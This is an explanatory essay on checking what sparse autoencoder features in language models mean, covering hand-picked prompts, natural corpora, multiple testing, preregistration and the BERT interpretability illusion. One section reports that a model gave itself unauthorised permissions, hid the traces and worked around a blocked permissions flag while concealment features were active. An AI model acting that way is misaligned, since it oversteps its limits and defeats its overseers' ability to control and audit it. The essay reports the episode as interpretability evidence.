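# Checking what a language model's feature means with hand-picked prompts, natural text and blind descriptions

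## Features, activations and two ways of finding out what a feature means

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. It does this through many layers of arithmetic, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts of that arithmetic represent. A typical finding is that one part of a network represents the Golden Gate Bridge, or deception. Researchers call such a part a feature, and much of the evidence for its label is usually a set of texts that activate it. Researchers often write or choose those texts themselves, but they can separately test whether the label also fits texts that nobody picked for the purpose.

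### From tokens to features

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer it holds a long list of numbers for each token. In the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, the main list is called the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds its output to it.

The simplest place to look for a meaning is a single neuron, a unit that produces one number. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes an ideal neuron. Its value is large at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and manipulating it shifts the output towards or away from blue things. Many real neurons instead respond strongly to several concepts that have no apparent connection, which researchers call polysemanticity. A common hypothesis is that models encode more concepts than they have numbers to represent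 them, so several concepts have to share the same numbers.

That is why much of the work has moved from neurons to directions. A direction is a set of weights, one for each number in the list. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the products gives a total that measures how strongly the list points in that direction.

To find useful directions without naming any concept in advance, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the model's list of numbers as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. For a token whose list is x, the SAE computes the activation of feature i, and then rebuilds the list from all the activations:

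activation of i = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x ≈ c + (activation of 1) × d₁ + (activation of 2) × d₂ + …

Here wᵢ and bᵢ are the weights and offset that detect the feature, dᵢ is the direction the feature writes, and c is a constant. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt list and large activations, and the second penalty pushes most activations to zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at each token. The rebuilt lists accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals, so the dictionary may leave out a good part of what the model computes.

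A "feature" can be a neuron, a direction or an SAE unit that someone proposes represents something. Barez and colleagues reserve the word for structures whose activation both predicts a concept and affects how the model expresses it. In practice, people tend to label a feature first and test the label later, if at all.

A small invented case makes the arithmetic concrete. Take a model whose lists have only three numbers, and a feature that somebody has labelled "expressions of doubt", with weights (1, −0.5, 2) and offset −1. At the token "might" the list is (1.2, 0.4, 2.3), so the activation is 1.2 − 0.2 + 4.6 − 1 = 4.6. At "train" the list is (0.5, 1.0, 0.1), the sum comes to −0.8, and the activation is therefore 0. Along a whole sentence the feature might look like this:

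| Token | I | think | the | train | might | be | late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0 | 2.1 | 0 | 0 | 4.6 | 0.8 | 0 |

The highest activation in the sentence is 4.6 and the average is about 1.1. Researchers use both summaries, which can differ widely. For example, a long page with a single "might" in it has a high maximum and an average near zero. The labels "doubt", "talk about the future" and "the word *might* and its neighbours" all fit the sentence's seven activations.

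### Starting from a concept or starting from a corpus

Researchers can settle on a feature's label in two broad ways. They can start with a role and look for the component behind it, or start with a component and look for its role (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*).

A researcher who starts from a concept, such as doubt, writes some prompts that express it ("I'm not sure the shop is open") and some that do not ("The shop is open"). These are hand-picked prompts. If she already has a candidate feature, she checks that it is active on the doubtful sentences and inactive on the others. If she has none, she can find candidates by contrastive selection, which means taking the features whose activations differ most between the two sets.

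*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of models that turn images and instructions into robot movements, contains a worked version. For each concept the researchers had 100 to 200 episodes of robot activity. They took each feature's highest activation in every episode, subtracted the mean for episodes without the concept from the mean for episodes with it, and divided by the standard deviation. Statisticians call the result Cohen's d. The researchers then weighted it by the feature's frequency and kept the top 64 features. If the doubt feature averaged 3.0 on doubtful prompts and 0.6 on the rest, with a standard deviation of 1.2, its d would be 2, which is a very large difference by the usual conventions. (An SAE offers millions of candidates for that top spot, which brings problems of its own.)

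A researcher can also start from a natural corpus and form a hypothesis afterwards. A natural corpus is a large body of text that people collected for other reasons, such as web pages, books or film subtitles. The researcher runs the feature over all of it, ranks the passages by activation, and looks for what the highest-ranked passages, called the top-activating examples, have in common. Templeton and colleagues drew the examples they display from the top 20 for each feature. One feature responded to trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes, and they called it "transit infrastructure". Someone writing prompts to test for that feature probably would not think to include wormholes.

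The main advantage of a corpus is that it can reveal a category the researcher did not have in mind. Sharkey and colleagues point out that searching with labelled data can only find concepts that somebody was already looking for. They also warn that a person reading top-activating examples brings prior beliefs and may project a familiar human concept onto something else. Even though the passages are selected without using the researcher's hypothesis, a reader who knows it may be influenced by it. This is one reason to have the description written by a person or model that has not been told the hypothesis.

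Suppose the top passages for the doubt feature turn out to be mostly weather forecasts. The feature was active on the researcher's prompts, but "predictions" now looks at least as good a label as "doubt", and she could not have learned this from her original prompts.

Many studies use both approaches. Templeton and colleagues first noticed one feature on a short Python function in which someone had misspelt a variable as "rihgt". To check whether the feature was specific to Python, they tried similar bugs in C and Scheme, and it was active there too. They then tried misspelt English prose to see whether it detected typos in general, and it was not active. It was active on division by zero and invalid inputs, which are not typos. After these tests they looked at dataset examples, which contained a still wider range of faults, and settled on the label "code error". They added that they had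 not shown the feature to cover every kind of error. Each hand-written test could have ruled out the current label, and the English prose did rule out "typos in general". Hand-picked prompts are much more useful for tests like these than for collecting more cases that agree with a label.

### Three claims inside one word

To say that the feature "means" doubt can be to claim any of three things:

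- **Response:** the feature is active when a text expresses doubt.
- **Exclusivity:** it is active only when a text expresses doubt.
- **Effect:** its activity makes the model's output more doubtful.

The "blue" neuron in the survey by Barez and colleagues satisfies all three, which can obscure the differences between them. Templeton and colleagues distinguish them as sensitivity, specificity and influence on behaviour.

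Hand-picked prompts bear most directly on response. The researcher writes sentences that express doubt and checks whether the feature is active on them. But Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity hard to measure at scale, because it is hard to generate text about a concept in an unbiased way. As a basic check, they took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in every one. Top-activating examples cannot show where a feature fails to respond, because they include only passages where it is active. To find expressions of doubt on which the feature stayed at zero, the researcher has to search the corpus for doubt separately.

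Natural text is better than hand-picked prompts for checking whether a feature responds only to the concept in its label. Templeton and colleagues drew about 1,000 activations of each of four features from the SAE's training text and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well each passage matched the proposed label. Passages with strong activation matched the label, but those with weak activation matched it less well, and the bridge feature also responded faintly to other San Francisco landmarks. The four features were chosen because they had straightforward interpretations, so the result is weak evidence about features in general.

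Hand-picked prompts can test exclusivity only against alternatives the researcher thought of. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) checks a feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" on a small set of sentences in four grades, from unrelated to coffee to plainly about it. Average and maximum activation both rose with each grade. This is decent evidence that the feature responds to coffee, but the set tests exclusivity only against its unrelated sentences. The researchers acknowledge that they could not run the feature over a large corpus.

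Neither approach shows that a feature affects the model's output. Both only observe the feature while the model reads, and a feature can track doubt perfectly even if the rest of the network doesn't use it. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) similarly notes that picking out features that accompany successful reasoning in natural traces is observational and does not show that they cause the success. To show causation, researchers have to amplify the feature (steering) or remove it (ablation), and then look at what the model writes.

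The distinction between response, exclusivity and effect matters because there is some evidence that they don't usually go together. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined ten SAE features that each responded to a particular first name. All ten were active on every paraphrased test prompt, but their exclusivity varied widely. The features for "Sid", "Eve" and "Adam" had selectivity ratios of 321 to 1, 165 to 1 and 80 to 1, yet ablating them had the smallest effects on the output. Across the ten features, selectivity and effect had a correlation of −0.56. With so few features, a correlation of that size could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that exclusive features are generally weak. The figures do rule out using exclusivity as a stand-in for effect.

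*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) compares descriptions drawn from the text that activates a feature with descriptions drawn from the feature's effect on the output. The first kind was better at capturing what activates the feature and the second was better at capturing its effect, often by wide margins. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) measures the overlap between the tokens on which a feature peaks and the output tokens that its direction most promotes. The score is the share of the first group that also appears in the second. If the doubt feature peaks on "might", "perhaps", "may" and "unsure", and only "might" and "perhaps" are among the tokens it most promotes, the score is 0.5.

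One could object that "meaning" is the wrong word. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) takes an openly behaviourist view, in which prompts are stimuli, generated tokens are responses, and a feature's meaning is the link between them. This view is reasonable and avoids some philosophical questions, but the researcher still has to decide which stimuli to present.

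### Features as evidence about models

Developers now cite features when they evaluate their own models. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic describes an automated pipeline that built pairs of contrasting texts to find SAE features for concepts chosen in advance, including deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. Anthropic then sampled transcripts from the model's training and flagged those in which a feature's maximum activation reached the 99th percentile of a reference set. In one flagged transcript, the model emptied files that it had no tool to delete while a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also includes readings of internal activations, in the chapter on whether the alignment assessment is reliable.

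Such labels quickly reach the press. In another episode, an early version of Mythos Preview gave itself permissions it was not supposed to have and wrote code to remove the traces, while features for strategic manipulation and concealment were active. Transformer's news article *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* presented this as a sign that the model knowingly broke rules.

That reading requires at least exclusivity, and the system card contains evidence for and against it. Anthropic discarded clusters of flagged transcripts because the model was only reading about the concept, or writing fiction in which a character invoked it. So a feature with an alarming label can be active for ordinary reasons. But when the model planned a way around a blocked permissions flag, features for evasion and secrecy were active even though its text didn't mention concealment, which is harder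 to explain by vocabulary.

A feature's effect on the model is even less straightforward. When Anthropic strongly amplified a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" in a transcript where the model had been searching for login credentials, the model mostly stopped searching, often with an explicit refusal. Someone who knew only the label would probably have predicted the opposite.

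## How the choice of prompts can produce the finding

A researcher with ten prompts and a large SAE can usually find a feature that separates the prompts containing a concept from those without it. The feature may well represent the concept. But it may also separate the prompts by chance, because she searched so many features, or respond to something else the positive prompts share. If she then tests it only on prompts where she expects it to be active, she may never notice the mistake. Fresh prompts protect well against chance matches, but much less against responses to something else the prompts share or against testing only where she expects activity.

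### Many features and few prompts

Suppose a researcher writes five sentences that express doubt and five that do not. She then searches a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 65,536 features for any that are active on all of the first five and none of the second five. Suppose also that no feature has anything to do with doubt, and that each is active on a random half of all prompts. A given feature then passes with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so she should expect 65,536 / 1,024 = 64 features to pass by chance.

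If each feature is instead active on a share p of prompts, the expected number of chance separators is 65,536 × p⁵ × (1 − p)⁵, which is only about 0.4 when p is 10%. The table gives the expected number under different conditions, with half of the prompts expressing doubt in each case.

| Each feature is active on | Ten prompts, no errors | Ten prompts, up to one error | Twenty prompts, no errors |
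|---|---|---|---|
| half of prompts | 64 | 704 | 0.06 |
| a tenth of prompts | 0.4 | 18 | 0.000002 |

Real features rarely separate prompts perfectly, so researchers may be tempted to allow an exception. The middle column shows how many more features then pass by chance. The last column shows the effect of testing the 64 survivors on ten new sentences, which takes a few minutes and leaves an average of about 0.06 features.

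A feature can be active in half of the prompts even though an SAE keeps most features at zero on any given token, because researchers often record a feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. A feature that is active on 1 token in 100 has about an even chance of being active somewhere in a 70-token prompt. Longer prompts therefore make chance separators more common, at least until most features are active in nearly every prompt.

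Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem. One standard correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false finds among the features a researcher accepts. It uses each feature's p-value, the probability that a meaningless feature would do at least as well. With m features and a tolerated false share q, the procedure finds the largest k such that the k-th smallest p-value is at most kq/m, and accepts the k features with the smallest p-values. In the example, a perfect separator has a p-value of 1/1,024, so with q at 10% the procedure accepts the perfect separators only if there are at least 640 of them. About 64 are expected by luck alone, which is 10% of 640.

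*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applies a different correction to 512 highly active features of a small model, Pythia-70M, on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. For each feature, Enkhbayar built a synthetic "knockoff" that correlates with the other features much as the original does but has no link of its own to whether a review is positive. A feature passed only if a classifier gave it clearly more weight than its knockoff. With a target of at most 10% false discoveries, 129 of the 512 features passed. Enkhbayar describes the other 75% as noise or spurious correlation. That overstates the result, because a feature can miss a strict threshold and still carry some information. The 10% guarantee is also approximate, because the method models activations with a bell curve, while SAE activations are mostly zeros.

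*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability (2025)* recommends a cruder check that needs no theory about how activations behave, which is to rerun the whole method on a randomised model or with shuffled labels. The p-value is one plus the number of random runs that do at least as well as the real one, divided by one plus the number of random runs. Our researcher would relabel her ten sentences at random, repeat the search and count the separators. If shuffled labels also give her about 64, her original 64 are not evidence of a real effect.

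The other common remedy is to choose features on one set of prompts and measure them on another. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) selected features on 7,063 prompts, with a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and kept 1,755 others for evaluation. This guards against choosing features that scored well by chance, but it does not show that the selected features affect the output. In one example, the model completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked that example after seeing their results. More generally, though, predictions based on how a feature varies with the output got the direction of the effect of removing it right in only 17–35% of cases.

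In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) also kept selection separate from testing. They wanted features that track dimensions of meaning such as sensation, emotion and social life. They reserved human ratings of 751 nouns for testing and used 426 nouns from other databases to find candidate features, each of which had to respond to at least five nouns of one category. They then reported the candidates that best matched the human ratings, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 for most dimensions.

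The final choice of the best match still used the test nouns, so those correlations are somewhat too high. The bias is probably small, because with 751 nouns the best of 10,000 unrelated features would reach a correlation of only about 0.15. A more serious problem is that the features may respond to narrower topics than their labels suggest. Among the examples that Chlapanis and colleagues could link to a public database, the "sensory" feature was automatically described as edible foods and oral content, and the "social" feature as family and kinship. A feature for food can correlate quite well with ratings of how sensory a noun is, and testing more nouns would not remove that correlation.

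### Cues that come with the concept

The calculation with 64 separators assumes that a feature's responses to different prompts are independent. Prompts by one author usually break that assumption. In the previous section's pair, "I'm not sure the shop is open" and "The shop is open", the first sentence expresses doubt, but it is also longer, is in the first person and contains a negation. A feature that responds to any of these would separate the pair. If the researcher writes ten more sentences in the same way, the feature will probably separate those too, so the figure of 0.06 no longer applies. Shuffling the labels doesn't help, because it breaks their link to these other cues as well as their link to doubt.

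In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) openly acknowledges the risk that the choice of prompts can produce the finding. Lee wrote 85 prompts from 17 philosophical cases, such as the square circle and the barber who shaves everyone who doesn't shave himself. Each case had a standard statement, three rewordings and a coherent control. Lee then selected two SAE features for each of four labels (coherent, contradiction, paradox and underdetermined) and displayed their activations on the same 85 prompts.

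One of the features was active on three of the 32 paradox prompts (9%) and on nothing else. If a feature were active on three of the 85 prompts at random, all three would be paradoxes about 5% of the time, and Lee was choosing from 16,384 features, so some could match by chance. Each paradox also appears in four wordings, so a single paradox could account for all three prompts. Lee calls the features candidates, notes that the same examples were used to select and display them, and warns that a few surface patterns could produce the specificity. These caveats help readers judge how much to discount the result, but only testing on new text could fix the problem.

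In a separate analysis of the same prompts, Lee checked whether surface cues alone could distinguish coherent from incoherent statements. A classifier that read the model's activations did so with a balanced accuracy of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. Classifiers that used only words, groups of letters or prompt length scored between 0.49 and 0.54. Testing for surface cues takes little work, and anyone who writes contrasting sets of prompts can do it before examining the model. But it can miss cues that simple word counts don't capture. For example, every coherent statement in Lee's set was a control, so something about the way Lee wrote controls could still have helped the activation classifier.

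Rewording the prompts is a stronger check. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, looked for features of the Big Five personality traits in a model with 8 billion parameters. A large language model wrote 500 pairs of sentences per trait, each pair describing the same situation with two opposite reactions. To be selected, a feature had to be active on at least 80 more sentences of one kind than of the other. With so many pairs, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be due to the wording of the sentences, so they had a related model paraphrase the whole dataset and applied the same thresholds. All five chosen features passed, although the gap for openness, 95 sentences, was not far above the minimum.

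The paraphrases rule out features that depend on one exact phrase, but they preserve much else from the originals. In a pair about comforting someone after a break-up, "warm, empathetic support" became "gentle, understanding encouragement", and the colder reply still set reasoning against emotion. A feature for affectionate vocabulary would pass the test with either version. The originals and paraphrases were also written by models from the same family, Qwen3. The extraversion feature was active on 148 of the 500 paraphrased introverted reactions, so even this controlled contrast doesn't support the claim that the feature responds only to extraversion.

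Chlapanis and colleagues have a similar problem with their generated sentences. They asked a language model to write ten sentences that ended in each noun and fit a theme such as "visual perception". They then removed the noun and measured the features just before its position. Removing the noun ensures that a feature cannot simply respond to it, but the theme puts the category into the surrounding text. They left the theme out for abstract nouns, so whether a sentence was written to a theme also depends on the category.

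Changing one thing at a time is more informative. *From Correlation to Cause*, whose ten first-name features appeared in the previous section, used sentences of one form, in which two people go to a place and one gives an object to the other. Each sentence stops after "to", and the model supplies the other person's name. The study made three separate changes.

Using new places and objects in the prompts changed the result only slightly. Ablating a feature lowered the model's preference for the right name by an average of 0.79 logits, compared with 0.89 before the change. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token.

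With new names, none of the ten features was the most active one for any name. Three other features were the most active instead, including one for Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate. The SAE had evidently learned broader features as well, and the researcher had focused on narrow ones because of the original 16 names. Part of the cause may be the SAE's training data, which consisted of 2,000 sentences with the same 16 names and the same form.

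When the sentence frame changed to "it was … who handed", the ten features stayed almost as active as before, but their average ablation effect fell to 0.42 logits. The effect for "Sid" dropped from 0.85 to 0.08, while "Mary" kept most of its effect. A researcher who had measured only activations would have concluded that the new frame barely affected the features.

Swaps of this kind still test only the cues that a researcher thinks of. Lee cites work in which supposed reasoning features tracked task format and vocabulary, which a researcher might not have suspected. Format and vocabulary vary naturally in text by many authors, which is another reason to move to a natural corpus.

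### Testing where one expects a yes

Even varied prompts can mislead a researcher if they all fit the researcher's hypothesis. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing their own triples. Someone who suspects "increasing even numbers" might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, get a yes both times, and announce that rule. The actual rule was any increasing sequence, so trying 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake. Only six of the 29 participants reached the right rule without first announcing a wrong one.

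People often cite the experiment as a demonstration of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that a "positive test strategy" explains many such results better. People test cases that they expect to have the property in question. This is different from avoiding refutation, because a positive test can come back negative. Whether it can do so depends on how the hypothesis relates to the truth, as the doubt feature shows:

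| What the feature really responds to | The label "doubt" is | New doubtful sentences | New sentences without doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt and confident forecasts | too narrow | always active, so the error stays hidden | active on forecasts |
| Doubt expressed with "might" | too broad | silent on "I'm not sure" | never active, so the error stays hidden |
| The word "might" in any sense | partly right | silent on "I'm not sure" | active on "the army's might" |

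The first row describes the situation of Wason's participants. In the second row, searching for counterexamples outside the label doesn't help, and the researcher needs more positive tests. For example, Templeton and colleagues tried misspelt English prose on their code-error feature. This was a positive test of the label "typos", and it refuted the label.

Klayman and Ha also showed that positive testing is often efficient, particularly when the property is rare. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 of a million passages, its label fits 1,000, and 500 passages are in both sets. A random passage that fits the label has a 50% chance of revealing the error, while one that doesn't fit has a chance of about 1 in 2,000. It is therefore sensible for a researcher to begin with positive tests, but she shouldn't stop there, because a label that is too narrow will pass all of them. When she tests passages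 that don't fit the label, she should choose near misses, such as confident forecasts, rather than random passages. "The shop is open" is so far from doubt that the feature's inactivity on it provides very little evidence for the label.

Having a language model write the prompts doesn't remove the problem. In *FALSIFYBENCH (2026)*, models played games modelled on Wason's task, and those that relied more on positive tests, which fit the current guess, were much less likely to find the rule. Occasional wrong answers from the judge made hardly any difference. The designers chose rules for which positive tests would rarely refute a wrong guess, so the result doesn't show that positive testing is bad in general. *Failing to Falsify (2026)*, a similar study, includes the same caveat, noting that a positive test can still refute a guess if the hidden rule is narrower. But a researcher who asks a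 model for "sentences that test whether this feature represents doubt" should check how many of them simply express doubt.

### What to write down before looking further

Once a researcher has a candidate label, every new activation she sees makes it easier to adjust the label until it fits. The simplest defence is a short record, which she makes before the next test. For the doubt feature it might read:

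- The feature is active when the writer of an English text expresses uncertainty, whatever words they use.
- It should stay at zero on confident forecasts, on negations, on first-person statements of fact and on "might" in the sense of strength.
- I will drop the label if the feature is silent on more than 20 of 100 new doubtful sentences, or active on more than 5 of 100 confident forecasts.
- I chose the feature with ten sentences (attached) and tried eight others while refining the label. None of the eighteen counts as evidence from here on.

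The numbers in the third line are a matter of judgement, but the sample size matters a great deal. If a feature is inactive on all five plain sentences tested, it could still be active on as many as 45% of such sentences, at the usual 95% confidence level. Testing 100 sentences and finding it inactive on all of them lowers that limit to about 3%.

A threshold is useful only if the claim could miss it. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four numerical thresholds for an explanation of a very small transformer before analysing it, so that a claim that missed its threshold could not quietly be replaced by a weaker one. McCann admits that, in the main test, the explanation passed three of the four trivially, because the prediction and the measurement were mathematically bound to agree. It missed the fourth, the only substantive one, by a factor of 1.74. The hypotheses in *From Correlation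 to Cause* have a related weakness. One of them lists three possible outcomes (the features are necessary, they contribute, or they have no effect), which together cover almost anything that could have happened. The paper also lists seven hypotheses, although it introduces them as four plus one.

Publishing such a record in advance is called preregistration. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues for it in studies of how models behave, citing the danger of results that don't hold up. In a large replication project in psychology, 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. To show the same danger with models, Vaccaro ran one experiment in 2,430 versions, varying the model, the prompts, the treatment of outliers and other choices. The experiment measured anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on a later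 estimate. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher could even pick three models that agreed and present their agreement as a robustness check.

Vaccaro's argument also applies to SAE features, though Vaccaro does not discuss them. Researchers studying a feature choose a layer, an SAE, prompts, a cut-off and a way to summarize activation (highest or average), and they can try another combination with almost no effort.

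The economist John Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, see little benefit in registering an experiment that anyone can rerun for a dollar. Vaccaro replies that cheap trials make it easier to search for a version that works, and that published code reproduces only the version the researcher kept. This is a good reply for prompts in particular, because code doesn't show how many sentences the researcher tried and discarded.

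Registration need not discourage chance discoveries, as some fear, provided researchers say which work is exploratory. Templeton and colleagues could still have found their code-error feature, for example. A registered test makes sense later, when somebody wants to rely on the feature's label. Critics also point out, correctly, that any one registered set-up is arbitrary. The usual answer is to register a range of prompts, layers and cut-offs and report all the results. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, likewise advise testing on random or complete slices of data and reporting the negative cases. They also caution that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

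The hardest objection to preregistration is that a researcher can explore first and register afterwards. Researchers using Vaccaro's template are supposed to give the full history of their pilot tests, which makes concealment riskier but relies on honesty. The problem is worse for research on features than for psychology. Recruiting participants takes weeks and leaves records, whereas the model and the SAE already exist and a test takes seconds, so nobody can confirm that the researcher hasn't already run it. A partial solution is to test the registered claim on text that appears after the registration date.

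## Measuring the feature on natural text

A feature that stays at zero on every control prompt may still activate mostly on text unrelated to its supposed concept. Any given concept is absent from most text, so even a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct activations. A researcher has to run the feature over a natural corpus to find the actual false alarm rate.

### Rare concepts and false alarms

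Suppose the doubt feature was inactive on 20 control prompts. If it were active on a share f of text without doubt, the chance of it being inactive on all 20 prompts would be (1 − f)²⁰, which is 5% when f is about 14%. At the 95% confidence level, this result is therefore consistent with a false-positive rate of up to about 14%.

If a concept appears in 1 passage in 1,000 and its feature never misses it, then in 100,000 passages the feature would be active on all 100 that contain the concept and on as many as 13,900 that don't. At that upper limit, fewer than 1 in 100 of its active passages would contain the concept. Doubt appears more often than once in 1,000 passages, but the Golden Gate Bridge is probably rarer.

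| Control texts, all inactive | False-positive rate could be as high as | Genuine share of active passages could be as low as |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 25% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 77% |

These are worst cases, and the true rate may be far lower. But a corpus can easily supply 10,000 control prompts, which is too many to write by hand.

Two numbers describe how well a feature matches its label on a corpus:

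- **Precision** is the share of active passages that contain the concept.
- **Recall** is the share of passages containing the concept on which the feature is active.

Precision measures exclusivity and recall measures response. If the concept appears in a share p of passages, and the feature has recall r and false-positive rate f, then

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

The terminology varies between papers. Templeton and colleagues use "sensitivity" to mean recall and "specificity" to mean something close to precision. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng use "precision" and "recall" the other way round in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), because they treat the label as a prediction of the feature's activity.

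Accuracy, the share of all passages on which feature and label agree, is a poor substitute for precision and recall. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 passages express doubt, and the feature is active on 800 of them and on 1,200 others. Its recall is 80%, its precision is 40% and its accuracy is 98.6%. A feature that was never active would have a higher accuracy, 99%. Oikarinen and colleagues tested accuracy and other scores by deleting half of the correct concept labels at random, which should lower any sensible score. Accuracy fell noticeably for only 24% of neurons, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell for 94%.

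### An illusion in BERT

The choice of corpus can also create an apparent meaning. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the meanings of single neurons in BERT, a language model from 2018. BERT adds a special token to each sentence, and people often use the 768 numbers it computes for that token as a summary of the sentence. The researchers computed these numbers for 624,712 sentences from four corpora: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. They read the ten sentences from each corpus that most activated a neuron.

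Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear but different meaning in each corpus. On Quora, the sentences that activated it most were questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, they described historical events and began with a date, and in the novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who had only the Quora questions would probably have concluded that the neuron responds to questions about song meanings.

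To see how common this was, the researchers annotated sets of ten sentences, with two annotators per set. Some sets contained the ten sentences that most activated a neuron, others contained the ten that most activated a random direction (768 random weights), and others contained random sentences. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

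| Ten sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

A pattern was almost six times as common in the neurons' top sentences as in random sentences, but the random directions show that this difference was not specific to neurons. Without random directions as a control, the neurons would have looked meaningful. With so few sets, the study could have missed a real difference of up to about 20 percentage points between neurons and random directions, but a pattern in the top ten was clearly very weak evidence that a neuron had a special role. The neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four corpora. The annotators knew the corpus, which may have made them readier to see patterns typical of it and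 so raised this average somewhat.

The random-direction control is easy to repeat for any feature. The researcher draws random weights to define a new direction, runs it over the same corpus, and gives its top passages to the same readers, mixed in with the real feature's. An SAE feature is zero at most tokens but a random direction is not, so she should also set a threshold on the random direction that makes the two active equally often. If readers find equally convincing labels for both, she needs stronger evidence of what the feature means.

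Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to three causes, one of which is that each corpus covers only a small range of possible English sentences. A simple classifier could identify with high accuracy which corpus a sentence came from using the 768 numbers, so the same direction leads to different kinds of sentence in each corpus.

This explains why the patterns differ, but not why there are patterns at all. The paper suggests that they arise from local coherence, meaning that BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and share a topic. In sets where annotators saw a pattern, the top sentences did resemble close neighbours more than in sets without one. A few unusual sentences also recur. In the Quora corpus, the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest accounted for 48% of all top-ten places, although the illusion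 persisted without them.

The remaining cause is annotator error. One annotator recorded 1.6 patterns per set and another only 0.56, so some of the patterns probably reflect the annotator more than the sentences.

The study also distinguishes three ways in which a model could represent a concept:

- A **global** concept has a direction along which it becomes steadily more common, whatever the starting point.
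- A **dataset-level** concept has such a direction only among the kinds of sentence found in one corpus.
- A **local** concept is a cluster of similar sentences, with no direction along which it becomes more common.

To look for such directions, the researchers sorted the sentences into five equal groups by activation and counted individual words in each group. A word's frequency would rise or fall steadily across the five groups by chance 1.7% of the time. It did so for 23–30% of neuron-word pairs in any one corpus but for only 1.9% in all four, so most of the trends were specific to some of the corpora. But some global directions seem to exist, because unrelated trends would have coincided in all four corpora for only about 0.5% of pairs.

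### How far the result carries over to SAE features

BERT's neurons differ from SAE features in ways that probably made the illusion worse. A BERT neuron has a value for every sentence, so every corpus has ten top-scoring sentences even if none is relevant to it, whereas an SAE feature can stay at zero throughout a corpus. The study also represented each sentence with a single list of numbers, which mixes everything in the sentence, while SAE features have a separate activation for each token. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked only informally at two earlier layers and suggested repeating the work with token-level numbers.

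Templeton and colleagues found some direct evidence that SAE features are easier to interpret than neurons. When Claude 3 Opus rated how well passages matched their labels, randomly chosen SAE features scored significantly higher than randomly chosen neurons. The comparison didn't include random directions, so it doesn't show how much apparent meaning the method would find even in those.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, ran the same SAE features on four corpora: the Pile (a mixture of many sources), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia and code from GitHub. Of 300 features sampled from a small model, 258 were active at least once in the Pile sample, but only 215 in the Wikipedia sample. For SAE features, then, a badly chosen corpus may often show no meaning at all where BERT would have shown a false one.

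The automatic descriptions generated from different corpora also stayed similar in wording, even where their scores changed a lot. This is mild evidence that the features don't change meaning between corpora as BERT's neurons did, but a general measure of text similarity could miss a real difference. SAE features are probably less prone to the illusion than BERT's neurons were, but the random-direction control is easy enough to run that there is little reason to skip it.

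### Choosing the text

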